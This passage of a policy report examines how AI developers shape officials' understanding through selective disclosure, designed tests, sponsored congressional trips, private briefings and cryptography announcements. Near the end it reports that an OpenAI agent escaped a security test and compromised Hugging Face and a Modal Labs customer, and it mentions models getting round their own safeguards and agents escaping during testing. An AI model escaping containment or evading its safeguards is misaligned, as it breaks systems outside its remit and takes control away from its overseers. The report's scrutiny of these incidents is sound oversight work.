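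A minority of senders, 17 per cent in the version with three balls out of 50, held back their best balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone, and earned less as a result. Some developers may have similar scruples, but an official watching a single demonstration can't tell which ones.

The students knew how many balls the sender had, and after every round they saw what the sender had left out. Officials usually have neither advantage. But the students met a new partner each time, so senders had no reputation to protect, whereas a developer that misleads a government may have to face the same officials again.

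*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, found a similar weakness. When senders could disclose two attributes of something instead of one, they revealed more bad news because they expected their audience to be suspicious of anything missing. The audience did not become more suspicious. If developers are candid partly because they expect tough questions, they may become less candid after many meetings with officials who don't ask them.

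AI suppliers do leave things out. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had completed about AI products for public-sector buyers. Of these, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of the 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance. If public buyers assumed the worst when results were missing, vendors would have had a strong reason to supply them. These were ordinary suppliers, and a fact sheet is different from a private briefing, so the figures are weak evidence of how frontier developers behave.

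Forcing developers to reveal every test would not always help, because it gives them a reason to run fewer tests. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, modelled a decision maker who wants a higher standard of safety than the firm doing the testing. Depending on how far the two disagree, both can be better off when the firm tests in private and chooses what to report.

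### When the developer designs the test

A developer can influence an official without hiding anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows this with a prosecutor who must report the full result of an investigation but can decide how to conduct it. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and convict the guilty 30 per cent if the investigation were perfect.

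The prosecutor can win more convictions with a cruder investigation. Of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, she knows there is a 50 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, so she convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

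Only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. If the judge acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is still right about only 70, because she convicts the 30 guilty defendants but acquits just 40 of the innocent ones.

An official deciding whether a model is safe enough to release could be in the judge's position. A developer could choose a test that all safe models and many unsafe ones pass, then publish the method and the result in full. This works because the official's decision is yes or no. The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief in guilt, which stays at 30 per cent across all defendants, but he can design the investigation to leave her just confident enough to convict in as many cases as possible. The theory also implies that he gains nothing from an investigation if the judge would convict anyway. By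 the same reasoning, a developer has little reason to show anything to an official who already trusts it.

The prosecutor's power depends on controlling all the evidence, so an unexpected witness could ruin his plan. Officials who can run their own tests, as AISI does, have a similar source of independent evidence. The theory also assumes that the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation and reasons perfectly about it. Officials often know less about a test's design and reason less well, so a developer might gain even more from persuading them than the theory predicts.

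### More than anyone can read

A developer might avoid all these problems by handing over everything, but an official has limited time to review it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, traces information capture to US law, which gives people commenting on a proposed rule almost no reason to be brief. A group with enough money and expertise can win by submitting more technical detail than poorer groups can keep up with. Those groups drop out, so the agency increasingly hears from one side.

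Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and nobody intends to overwhelm them. She was writing about pollution rules, and the public comments on AI policy that Tran and colleagues studied showed little sign of the same thing. But her point about attention applies well beyond formal rulemaking. If a developer sends 400 pages of test results to an official who has an hour, she will read the summary, and whoever wrote it has chosen what she sees. Like Milgrom's buyer, she can take in only a few facts, but she may also feel that she has the whole record.

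### Choosing the question

A demonstration also directs officials' attention. Suppose a developer shows officials how well its model finds security flaws, and shows them every attempt. They will leave with an accurate idea of that ability, but they may spend the next month discussing it and never ask how the company uses the model internally. This is agenda-setting, in which a company influences which problems officials discuss and how they define them.

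Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society, but none from industry. Agenda-setting was the channel of industry influence mentioned most often, in 15 interviews, and nine interviews mentioned companies controlling or selectively releasing information. The experts described companies steering discussion towards some risks and away from others, and setting the measurements that everyone else uses. These are the experts' impressions, and they don't establish how often the steering changed a policy.

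A developer who chooses the topics of a demonstration can mislead an official even if the evidence is complete and she interprets it perfectly, so better statistics can't correct for this kind of agenda-setting. Agenda-setting is also harder to object to than a hand-picked success, because developers often notice new problems before anyone else, and an official who refused to discuss the topics they raised would hear about some dangers late. She needs to write a list of questions before the meeting so that she can see which ones the demonstration left unanswered.

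### What an official needs to know

To interpret a demonstration, an official needs to know who chose the task. Even a live demonstration can mislead, because staff can rehearse twenty tasks and show only the one that the model always gets right. This kind of selection is much harder if the official names the task herself on the day, although the developer may still have decided what sort of task the meeting will cover.

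She also needs to know how many attempts the staff made and under what conditions. The count should include rehearsals and attempts with different instructions, since *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that small changes in a prompt can substantially alter the results. She should also ask how much computing power the model used and whether a person helped it.

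Officials have the most difficulty discovering what the developer left out. The same guidelines give the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on reporting AI tests, proposes that developers disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and whether the published scores came from a version other than the one they released. It also proposes a record of who received the results and when, so that an official could see whether another audience had seen results that she had not.

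If the staff can't or won't say how many attempts they made, the official can still take that uncertainty into account. In the example of the faulty program, if she thinks one attempt and ten attempts are equally likely, she should put the chance of a strong model at about 27 per cent. A single random attempt would justify 43 per cent, so a developer that tried only once has a good reason to keep a record that proves it.

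## Site visits: who pays, who is seen and what the rules allow

The host of a demonstration chooses what an official sees in that hour, while the organiser of a whole trip also chooses which developers, critics and users of AI she meets, and which of them she has dinner with. The US House of Representatives requires its members and aides to report trips paid for by private bodies, known as sponsored travel, to the House Clerk, who publishes the papers. These usually include the invitation list, an hour-by-hour agenda and the costs, so anyone can work out how a group of aides spent its time.

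AI trips are a small part of this travel. JNS's *Israel tops list of privately funded congressional travel destinations in 2026* (2026) puts all privately funded congressional travel at about $1.62 million for the first four months of the year. The four largest sponsors paid about half of that, and none was a technology group. But AI trips are aimed at the few dozen aides who work on AI law.

### Three days in San Francisco

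The Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit, took congressional aides to San Francisco from 16 to 18 June 2025. It says its mission is to help the public, Congress and federal agencies understand AI (profile on the volunteering site Idealist, *Innovative Future Collective*). Two Democratic fundraising consultants founded it, and Sludge (2026), an investigative news outlet, reported that Google and Amazon are among its backers. *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (Moore, 2026) found that 12 of its 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists. The collective has since taken aides to New York, Los Angeles and London.

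The House Clerk's *House Invitee List* for the San Francisco trip has 28 names. Most worked for members or committees of Congress, but three worked for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and one for the White House. The sponsor had to explain why it invited each person, and it gave the same reason for all 28: "Official Duties encompass AI topics".

The agenda began with lunch at Zipline, a company that makes delivery drones. The group then went to AI Startup School, a conference run by the investor Y Combinator, to hear 45-minute lectures by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Dinner was with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the gravest risks from AI. On the second day the group spent two hours at Stanford's AI laboratory and two at a public hospital that uses AI, saw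 a 90-minute demonstration at Anthropic and attended a dinner panel on AI and defence.

Excluding travel, this comes to 12 hours and 45 minutes. Companies had a third of that time: two hours at Zipline, 90 minutes at Anthropic and 45 minutes with Altman. University researchers had 2 hours and 45 minutes, the hospital had two hours and Hendrycks had 90 minutes. The remaining 2 hours and 15 minutes went to the defence panel, whose members are not listed on the agenda. If they all worked for defence contractors, the companies' share would rise to about half.

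Hours are a crude measure. The Hendrycks dinner took up 90 minutes, but the timetable gave him only 15 minutes to speak and 30 to answer questions, with the rest for arrivals, introductions and housekeeping. He therefore had as long as Altman, but the aides could question Hendrycks over a meal, while Altman was giving a conference lecture. Dinner was also where lobbying influenced California's legislators, and on this trip the only named dinner guest came from a group that warns about AI. A developer planning the trip purely for its own benefit would probably have kept that evening for itself.

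The aides stayed at the Ritz-Carlton for $389 a night. The sponsor attached a price list of other hotels, some about $100 cheaper, and said the cheaper ones were in unsafe areas, were too small or had nowhere to hold breakfast meetings. Flights cost $473 a head and the two dinners $157. In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, a larger gift had less influence than a small one, so the hotel bill is a poor guide to a trip's influence.

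### Eight companies in three days

Software.org, the foundation of the software trade body BSA, ran a trip to the same city from 8 to 10 April 2026. Its agenda, *House Staffdel to San Francisco, CA* (2026), lists eight daytime stops, all of them companies: Autodesk, Salesforce, SAP, IBM, Adobe, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies had 13.25 of the 17.25 programme hours, or 77 per cent.

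The sponsor's two dinners took up the other four hours. BSA's president moderated the first, at which a hospital group, a bank and an energy company discussed how they use AI agents. The second was about quantum computing, with speakers from IBM, a government laboratory and Stanford. No listed speaker came from a consumer group, a trade union or an organisation that studies the dangers of AI. Nearly 90 House aides received invitations and eight went, along with nine Senate aides. The group was almost evenly split between the parties.

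Software.org called the trip "Enabling Adoption of AI, Agentic Systems, & Emerging Technologies for Economic Growth". *Connecting the Dots*, its account of the visit, gives the central question as how policymakers can enable innovation and adoption while making sure that companies develop and deploy the technology responsibly. It is sensible to ask companies that sell AI to businesses about this, but adoption is already the goal in that question. An aide who wanted to know whether some uses should be banned would have had to ask hosts who all had something to sell.

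But company hosts don't all give the same message. The IBM speaker, a designer, promised his "very personal opinions", put the term AI in quotation marks and called for strict governance. His abstract said that only some large language models are useful, and only when people design and apply them appropriately. An aide could have left that session more sceptical of AI.

Aides on the 2025 San Francisco trip met a much wider range of people than those on the Software.org trip, but programmes like Software.org's may be more common. Moore (2025) reported in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* that agendas for sponsored trips typically lack watchdog organisations. In April 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, took aides around Los Angeles. The House Clerk's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for that trip lists daytime visits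 to SpaceX, Amgen, Universal Studios, Disney, Apple, Universal Music and Infineon, and a dinner at Amazon's film studios. The Universal Music session covered the risks of generative AI and the company's deals to license music for AI training. Record companies and AI developers disagree about what developers should pay for, so aides on sponsored trips sometimes hear from the developers' opponents, at least when those opponents are also large companies.

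### The Austin trip and the draft AI bill

The ITI Institute took House aides to Austin, Texas, from 26 to 28 May 2026. Its parent is the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body that lobbies for a federal AI law that would override state laws. The trade body and companies including Google, Dell, Amazon, Cisco, AMD and Samsung hosted just over 14 of the nearly 17 programme hours, according to the agenda in the ITI Institute's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2026). The University of Texas had 85 minutes, and a baseball club had 80 minutes to show how baseball uses AI.

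On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI law. It would require outside safety audits of large developers twice a year and stop states from passing new AI regulations for three years. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) linked the draft to the trip, reporting that a dozen aides went and that the draft came out four days after they returned.

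The sponsor's papers give different figures. Twelve aides accepted, but two did not travel. Shaw lists one of those two, Representative Valerie Foushee's legislative director, as having gone. The group came back on 28 May, seven days before the draft appeared. One aide had permission to stay until 31 May, which may explain the figure of four days.

Neither interval shows that the trip influenced the draft. As members of different parties, Obernolte and Trahan would have had to settle most of the 269-page text well before the aides left for Austin. Nobody from either member's office went on the trip. The institute had invited two of Obernolte's aides, and Software.org and ITIF had invited the same two on their April trips, but neither aide appears on any of the three lists of travellers.

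The contents of the draft don't settle the matter. It blocked new state laws, as the trade body wanted, and the body's chief executive praised it. But Shaw describes the campaign for such a block as years long, so the industry had many earlier chances to press for it. The draft also made audits compulsory, although the trade body had lobbied for voluntary safety standards.

The offices whose aides travelled most went against the industry. Representative Ted Lieu's legislative director went to Austin and had also been on the Innovative Future Collective's Los Angeles trip in February (Innovative Future Collective, 2026). One of Foushee's aides went on both the Software.org trip and the ITIF trip within a month. Lieu and Foushee both rejected the draft on the day it came out. They and Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (Rep. Ted Lieu, *House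 AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, 2026). They might have objected more strongly without the trips, but the trips did not win their support.

Any effect of the Austin trip is more likely to show up later. Three of the ten travellers were lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has a subcommittee that oversees AI. One of them, Lin (2026), wrote in his travel request that the visit "will inform my work" on legislation and oversight. Informing officials' work is the official purpose of such trips, and it is also why companies host them. To show influence, an investigator would need to find something a host asked for in Austin, see it appear in a later version of the bill, and show that the committee would not have added it anyway.

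### What the filings leave out

The papers contain almost nothing about what hosts told their visitors. The whole entry for the Anthropic stop is "Demonstration of AI technology at Anthropic Headquarters", with a time and an address. It omits the speakers, the tasks the model attempted and the number of attempts, which an official needs to know to interpret a demonstration. The papers also don't show whether a host at any of these stops mentioned a bill.

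A sponsor's agenda also mainly shows what was planned. Travellers sign a statement that they took part in the activities on it, and some sponsors update it. ITIF marked the day that one aide missed, and the ITI Institute corrected the timings and speakers on its agenda after the trip. However, the syllabus for an August 2025 Stanford course describes a planned three-hour simulation of a national security crisis that does not appear in its timetable.

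The speakers' job titles are more informative. According to the Austin agenda, Google's "experts" would demonstrate how the company's technologies fit together, but all four Google speakers worked in policy or external affairs. At Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, three of the four speakers ran factory operations. An aide is more likely to discount what she hears from a policy manager than from an engineer.

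The titles also show that no warehouse worker or union was on the programme for the aides' tour of an Amazon warehouse, even though the tour was to cover worker safety and what automation means for jobs. The only speaker was the warehouse's senior operations manager, who could not give an employee's account of working alongside the robots. He may still have been frank and well informed, and 45 minutes in a working warehouse will teach an aide things that no written briefing can.

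None of the forms record what the aides believed before and after the trips. Travellers are asked to describe the meetings they attended, and some just refer to the agenda. The filings are therefore good evidence of whom aides met but weak evidence of how the meetings affected their beliefs.

### What the House rules require

House Rule 25 limits the gifts that members and their staff may accept, and its fifth clause covers sponsored travel. The House Clerk's *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* for the Stanford course includes all the forms. The sponsor must list everyone it is inviting and explain why, attach an hourly agenda, and estimate the cost of flights, hotels and meals. It must also certify that no registered lobbyist or foreign agent is paying for any part of the trip.

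The aide sends these papers to the House Ethics Committee at least 30 days before leaving, with a signed statement from the member she works for that the trip serves her official duties and won't look like private gain. She can't go until the committee approves. After the trip, the sponsor has ten days to tell her the actual costs, and she has 15 days from her return to file everything with the Clerk.

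The rules are stricter for sponsors that employ lobbyists. Such a sponsor may pay only for a one-day event, with one night in a hotel, or two if it can justify the second, and its lobbyists may have almost no part in planning the trip. A sponsor without lobbyists can pay for a tour of several days, but no registered lobbyist may accompany the travellers. Universities are exempt from these limits.

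A technology company that employs lobbyists therefore can't pay for a three-day tour of its industry, but it can host a stop on a tour that a nonprofit pays for, even if the nonprofit has very close ties to the company. The nonprofit has to declare money that others gave it to finance the trip, but not general donations. A company can thus donate to a nonprofit all year, host its visitors in the summer and appear in the disclosure documents only as a stop on the agenda.

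In the summer of 2026, Center Forward, a group that does not disclose its donors, took House aides to Seattle, where Salesforce executives briefed them on how Congress should set limits for AI. Shaw (2026), in *Dark Money Group Sends Staffers to Tech and Pharma HQs*, found that Salesforce had reported giving the group $55,000 in 2025 and another $70,000 by May 2026. Amazon, another host, had also reported funding it. Readers can connect the hosts to the funding only because both companies publish their donations. Center Forward invited one aide, an adviser to Representative Trahan, for his "insights on negotiations" over federal rules for frontier AI.

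A trade body can be even closer to the nonprofit that sponsors the trip. The ITI Institute declared that it alone had planned and paid for the Austin trip, and its trade body's general counsel spoke at the opening dinner. One of Software.org's three organisers worked in government relations at BSA and was due to fly out with the aides. The rules allow this as long as the employee is not a registered lobbyist, and many people in government relations are not.

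The Ethics Committee checks a trip's paperwork more than its content. The sponsor's form has no question about whether the programme includes anyone who disagrees with the hosts. Approval also comes late. The committee's letters for the five trips to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Stanford are dated one to five days before departure. Stanford had told its guests a month earlier that it was about to book their flights. By the time of approval, the committee could stop a trip, but adding a speaker would be hard.

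The ITIF trip shows how lenient the committee can be. One aide asked for permission less than 30 days ahead, and the committee approved her request but warned that it would refuse the next late one. The agenda included a briefing on film piracy and a "theme park experience" at Universal Studios. Four sitting members of Congress, two from each party, are honorary co-chairs of the foundation. Software.org invited the chief of staff to Representative Michael Guest, who chairs the Ethics Committee. The chief of staff did not go, and an invitation sent to nearly 90 people does not look like an attempt to win over the committee. But committee members and their staff are judging sponsors that they and their colleagues know well.

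### Visits run by a university or by members

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI holds a three-day course for congressional aides each summer. The August 2025 course had 23.5 hours of sessions, on subjects including how neural networks learn, chips, privacy, health care, jobs and regulation. Almost all the speakers were academics or scientists at a national laboratory. A one-hour industry panel featured an investor, the founder of an AI governance company and policy heads from Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's chief financial officer also shared a dinner session with Fei-Fei Li and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The institute ran the course again this August with a similar programme (Stanford HAI, 2026).

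The table adds up the programme hours of four trips from their agendas, leaving out travel, breaks and receptions.

| Who hosted or spoke | Innovative Future Collective, June 2025 | Software.org, April 2026 | ITI Institute, May 2026 | Stanford, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, investors and trade bodies | 4h 15m | 13h 15m | 14h 5m | 1h |
| Universities and public laboratories | 2h 45m | none | 1h 25m | 21h |
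| AI safety nonprofit | 1h 30m | none | none | none |
| Hospital or sports club | 2h | none | 1h 20m | none |
| Mixed or unnamed panels | 2h 15m | 4h | none | 1h 30m |
| Total | 12h 45m | 17h 15m | 16h 50m | 23h 30m |
| Industry share | 33% | 77% | 84% | 4% |

Stanford spent about $1,480 on one aide for three nights, while the ITI Institute spent about $1,770 on Lin for two, so the university's trip was no more expensive. But a university has its own interests and ties to industry. OpenAI's finance chief co-chaired the advisory group of a Stanford research centre on the digital economy, and the centre's director gave the first evening's talk on AI and jobs. Academics also can't show aides a developer's unreleased models. An aide who took only the Stanford course would understand the technology better than one who had been to Austin, but would have seen less of how companies make and use it.

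Members of Congress can also organise their own visits. In May 2026 Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer, who co-chair the House Democrats' commission on AI, spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area. Gottheimer's official account, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California's Bay Area* (2026), lists meetings with academics, students, teachers, labour experts, startup founders, companies and state officials. The places it names are a national laboratory, Stanford and a community college. The industry-sponsored agendas included no labour experts or teachers, so the members seem to have sought out a wider range of people than trade bodies do.

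The public can check much less about this visit than about the sponsored ones. The release does not name the companies, give a timetable or state who paid. If public money covered the trip, the members did not have to file the papers that make it possible to count the hours in Austin. The Washington Times (2026) describes taxpayer-funded official delegations as among the least transparent forms of congressional travel.

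Removing the sponsor also does not end the influence of people's existing ties. In January the Revolving Door Project (2026), a watchdog group, published a letter to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, objecting that he had chosen commission members with close ties to large technology companies. Five months later the commission's co-chairs rejected the draft bill that the technology industry's trade body had welcomed.

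## Briefings, demonstrations and training sessions

A group that flies House aides to California has to file an agenda and a guest list, but a chief executive who meets the aides' bosses in Washington files nothing about the conversation. US lobbying reports list how much a company spent and the subjects it raised, but not which officials its executives met, so the public usually learns about private meetings from reporters.

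Officials in Washington learn from developers in four main ways, and these differ in how much control the official has.

| Form | Who chooses the content | Who else is usually there | What the official can check afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private meeting with an executive | Mostly the executive, though the official can ask questions | Aides to both | Any claim that outsiders also know about |
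| Closed demonstration of an unreleased model | The developer | Other invited officials | Very little until the developer releases the model |
| Confidential or classified briefing | The developer, or the agency that passes on its findings | Only people with permission to hear it | Whatever cleared experts can test for her |
| Product training for staff | The trainer, who may work for the vendor | Colleagues from other offices | Most of it, by using the product |

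### The dinner and the forums of 2023

On 15 May 2023, the evening before he first testified to Congress, Sam Altman had dinner at the Capitol with about 60 House members and demonstrated ChatGPT to them. Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, hosted the dinner, and Johnson told CNBC that the demonstrations had amazed many of the guests. The guests could easily check what they had seen by typing the same requests into ChatGPT at home, because it was already public.

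The next day Altman told a Senate hearing that he wanted a government agency to regulate AI. Some senators were already alarmed. Josh Hawley compared the technology to the atomic bomb, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. By June 2026 Altman was urging Congress not to make developers get approval before releasing a model. He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but a member of Congress who had simply trusted him in 2023 would have had to change position too.

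The dinner's two hosts have since taken different approaches to legislation. Johnson, now Speaker of the House, praised the industry's voluntary principles in September 2026 and did not commit to any legislation. That summer, Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced a bill to let the government order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system.

The Senate tried a broader format between September and December 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. The guests included Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as well as union leaders, civil rights advocates and academics. Senators chose the guests, so the executives had to make their case in front of people who disagreed with them. Some senators objected to the exclusion of reporters, but the organisers published written statements from the participants.

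### Altman's visits in June and July 2026

Sam Altman went to Capitol Hill in early June 2026. According to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted lawmakers to pay for testing by the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement that models be approved before release. The department's testing center, CAISI, has a small budget, and better tests would help the government check OpenAI's claims, so the advice was not plainly self-serving. But it would have left OpenAI free to release a model whatever the tests found.

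Early access to AI models gave officials a chance to influence OpenAI, as well as the reverse. The White House was worried about GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. The company also made significant changes at the government's request before it released the model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026).

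The July visit came while officials were writing the framework for reviewing new models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, announced it a week ahead and said Altman would describe a new family of models and how they would affect work. Lehane also wanted a process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was in Washington the week of the announcement to lobby for his own plan, which resembled one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials designing the reviews were therefore hearing from the heads of two companies whose models would have to undergo them.

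*What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) describes the planned presentation, drawing on an Axios report. The centrepiece was to be a model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Altman also meant to promote teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, and to seek quick approval. According to the article, he would preview the model's record of getting round its own safeguards as well.

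OpenAI had published the proof in May and outside mathematicians had verified it, so an official could check the mathematics without trusting the company. The proof was good evidence that the model could do original research. But OpenAI had chosen which success to show, and the proof did not show whether the company could keep the model contained.

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a security test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agent also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. On 29 July Altman met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno, according to their spokespeople. *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (American Bazaar, 2026) also lists Senator Jon Husted among those he met. *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*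 (Rozen, 2026) reports that Altman said he had discussed the hack "a little bit" and that it was not the focus of the meetings.

By Altman's account, the senators spent most of the time on models that nobody outside OpenAI could examine freely, and little on an incident they could have asked two other companies about. They may have been content with that, since they also learned about products that could soon affect their constituents. Almost everything the public knows about the conversations comes from Altman.

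Other members put their questions in writing. On 10 August House Democrats sent a letter with 29 signatures to OpenAI and one with 22 to Anthropic. They asked how the companies' agents had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored them during testing and what protocols Anthropic had introduced since. Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, described these as details the labs had been reluctant to volunteer. With a letter, the official rather than the lab chooses the subject, and any answer leaves a record. But the signatories belonged to the minority party and could not compel a reply.

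Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, was also due to meet Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang that week (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Two months later Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make developers give a federal safety board access to new models at least 45 days before release. The board would also set enforceable standards. If he did meet them, it did not persuade him to rely on voluntary measures.

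### The White House lunch

On 29 September President Trump had lunch with the leaders of the largest AI companies, including Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Vice President JD Vance, Bessent and Johnson were also there. The Associated Press report *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) named only executives and senior officials as guests.

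Trump and several executives signed an accord that day. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted the principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Johnson called the accord a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry".

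This meeting left a better record than most. Trump posted the seating chart and the accord, so anyone can see who sat beside him and what the companies promised. It will be much harder to find out whether they keep those promises, because each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of appointing about ten people to oversee it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

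When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). He was judging his lunch guests rather than their controls, which is the sort of reasoning that Kwak's theory of status and relationships predicts. But the lunch can't have produced Trump's opposition to regulation, because he had promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology.

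The executives also wanted different things. Amodei had called for leading companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk had said that safety measures needed time to catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), published two weeks before the lunch, describes resistance in Washington to the industry's warnings. At the White House, Amodei told reporters that the technology had "very real risks". A voluntary accord was closer to what the president already wanted than to what his most worried guests had asked for.

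Two academics, Robin Jia of the University of Southern California and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, criticised the reliance on self-policing to the Associated Press after the companies had settled the text. At one of Schumer's forums, they could have objected to the executives in person.

### Two cryptography disclosures

Two announcements about cryptography, made within a week, show how much the way a developer discloses a discovery affects what officials can check. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private.

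On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids in many dimensions. Governments are adopting it because they expect it to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. One paper presented a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems.

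The proofs came in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. An official who distrusts Anthropic and knows no mathematics can still ask any competent person to run the check. The check shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but she needs cryptographers to tell her whether the theorem threatens the systems her government uses.

She had some to turn to. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack did not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American lattice-based standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised governments to carry on adopting the standards. On 3 December NIST announced that it had made its own assessment and remained confident in them. NIST has an interest in defending its own standards, so it helps that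 the panel had reached the same conclusion separately and that other experts can read the papers and disagree.

The second disclosure gave outsiders far less information. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name any algorithm and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies would not publish their methods.

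The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". On 2 December, three days before the joint statement, US agencies issued two notices about the discoveries. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), in the newsletter The Rupture Brief, one notice from three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The other, from the National Security Agency alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both may be right, since a weakness can be serious without being easy to exploit today. But a legislator could not tell from the research alone how worried to be.

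Britain's cybersecurity agency provided an outside check. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that the agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid after a briefing from the United States. The agency too saw no immediate threat. The confirmation carries weight because Britain employs its own cryptographers and gains nothing from flattering two American companies. But the agency learned of the discovery from the US government, and outsiders cannot examine its reasoning.

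The companies' own conduct provides a second, weaker check. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that both had moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Companies rarely take on that much work to make a claim look good. It is also mildly reassuring that two competitors announced the weaknesses together, but their statement doesn't make clear whether they had found the same ones.

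Openness about one discovery can also mislead people about others. Officials who read the lattice papers on 30 November had accurate, checkable evidence of what Anthropic's models could do in cryptography. Anthropic almost certainly knew by then about the weaknesses that the government announced two days later. It had good reason to keep quiet about them, but anyone who relied on the papers alone would have underestimated the models.

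### When an early warning is a public service

Developers argue that telling officials early what their models can do serves the public. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

The argument is strong for the December weaknesses. The government could act on the news, because replacement standards already existed and the NSA could urge the most sensitive networks to adopt them faster. The government also had staff who could test the claim. If the companies had published the methods at once, criminals and hostile states could have used them before anyone had replaced the vulnerable systems.

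An earlier case shows that secrecy need not last long. In June 2026 Anthropic privately told the designers of HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, that Claude had found a way to attack it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) made the attack public on 28 July, and the company announced it the same day on NIST's forum for cryptographers. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that the attack cut the work needed to recover a key in HAWK's smallest version from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of some 67 million times. The larger versions remained impractical to attack.

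HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after publication, according to qtonicquantum's newsletter *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*. They could act that quickly because they had already had weeks to check the mathematics. Two rounds of expert review had missed the flaw. Nobody yet relied on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish everything without putting users at risk, which was not true of the algorithms at issue in December.

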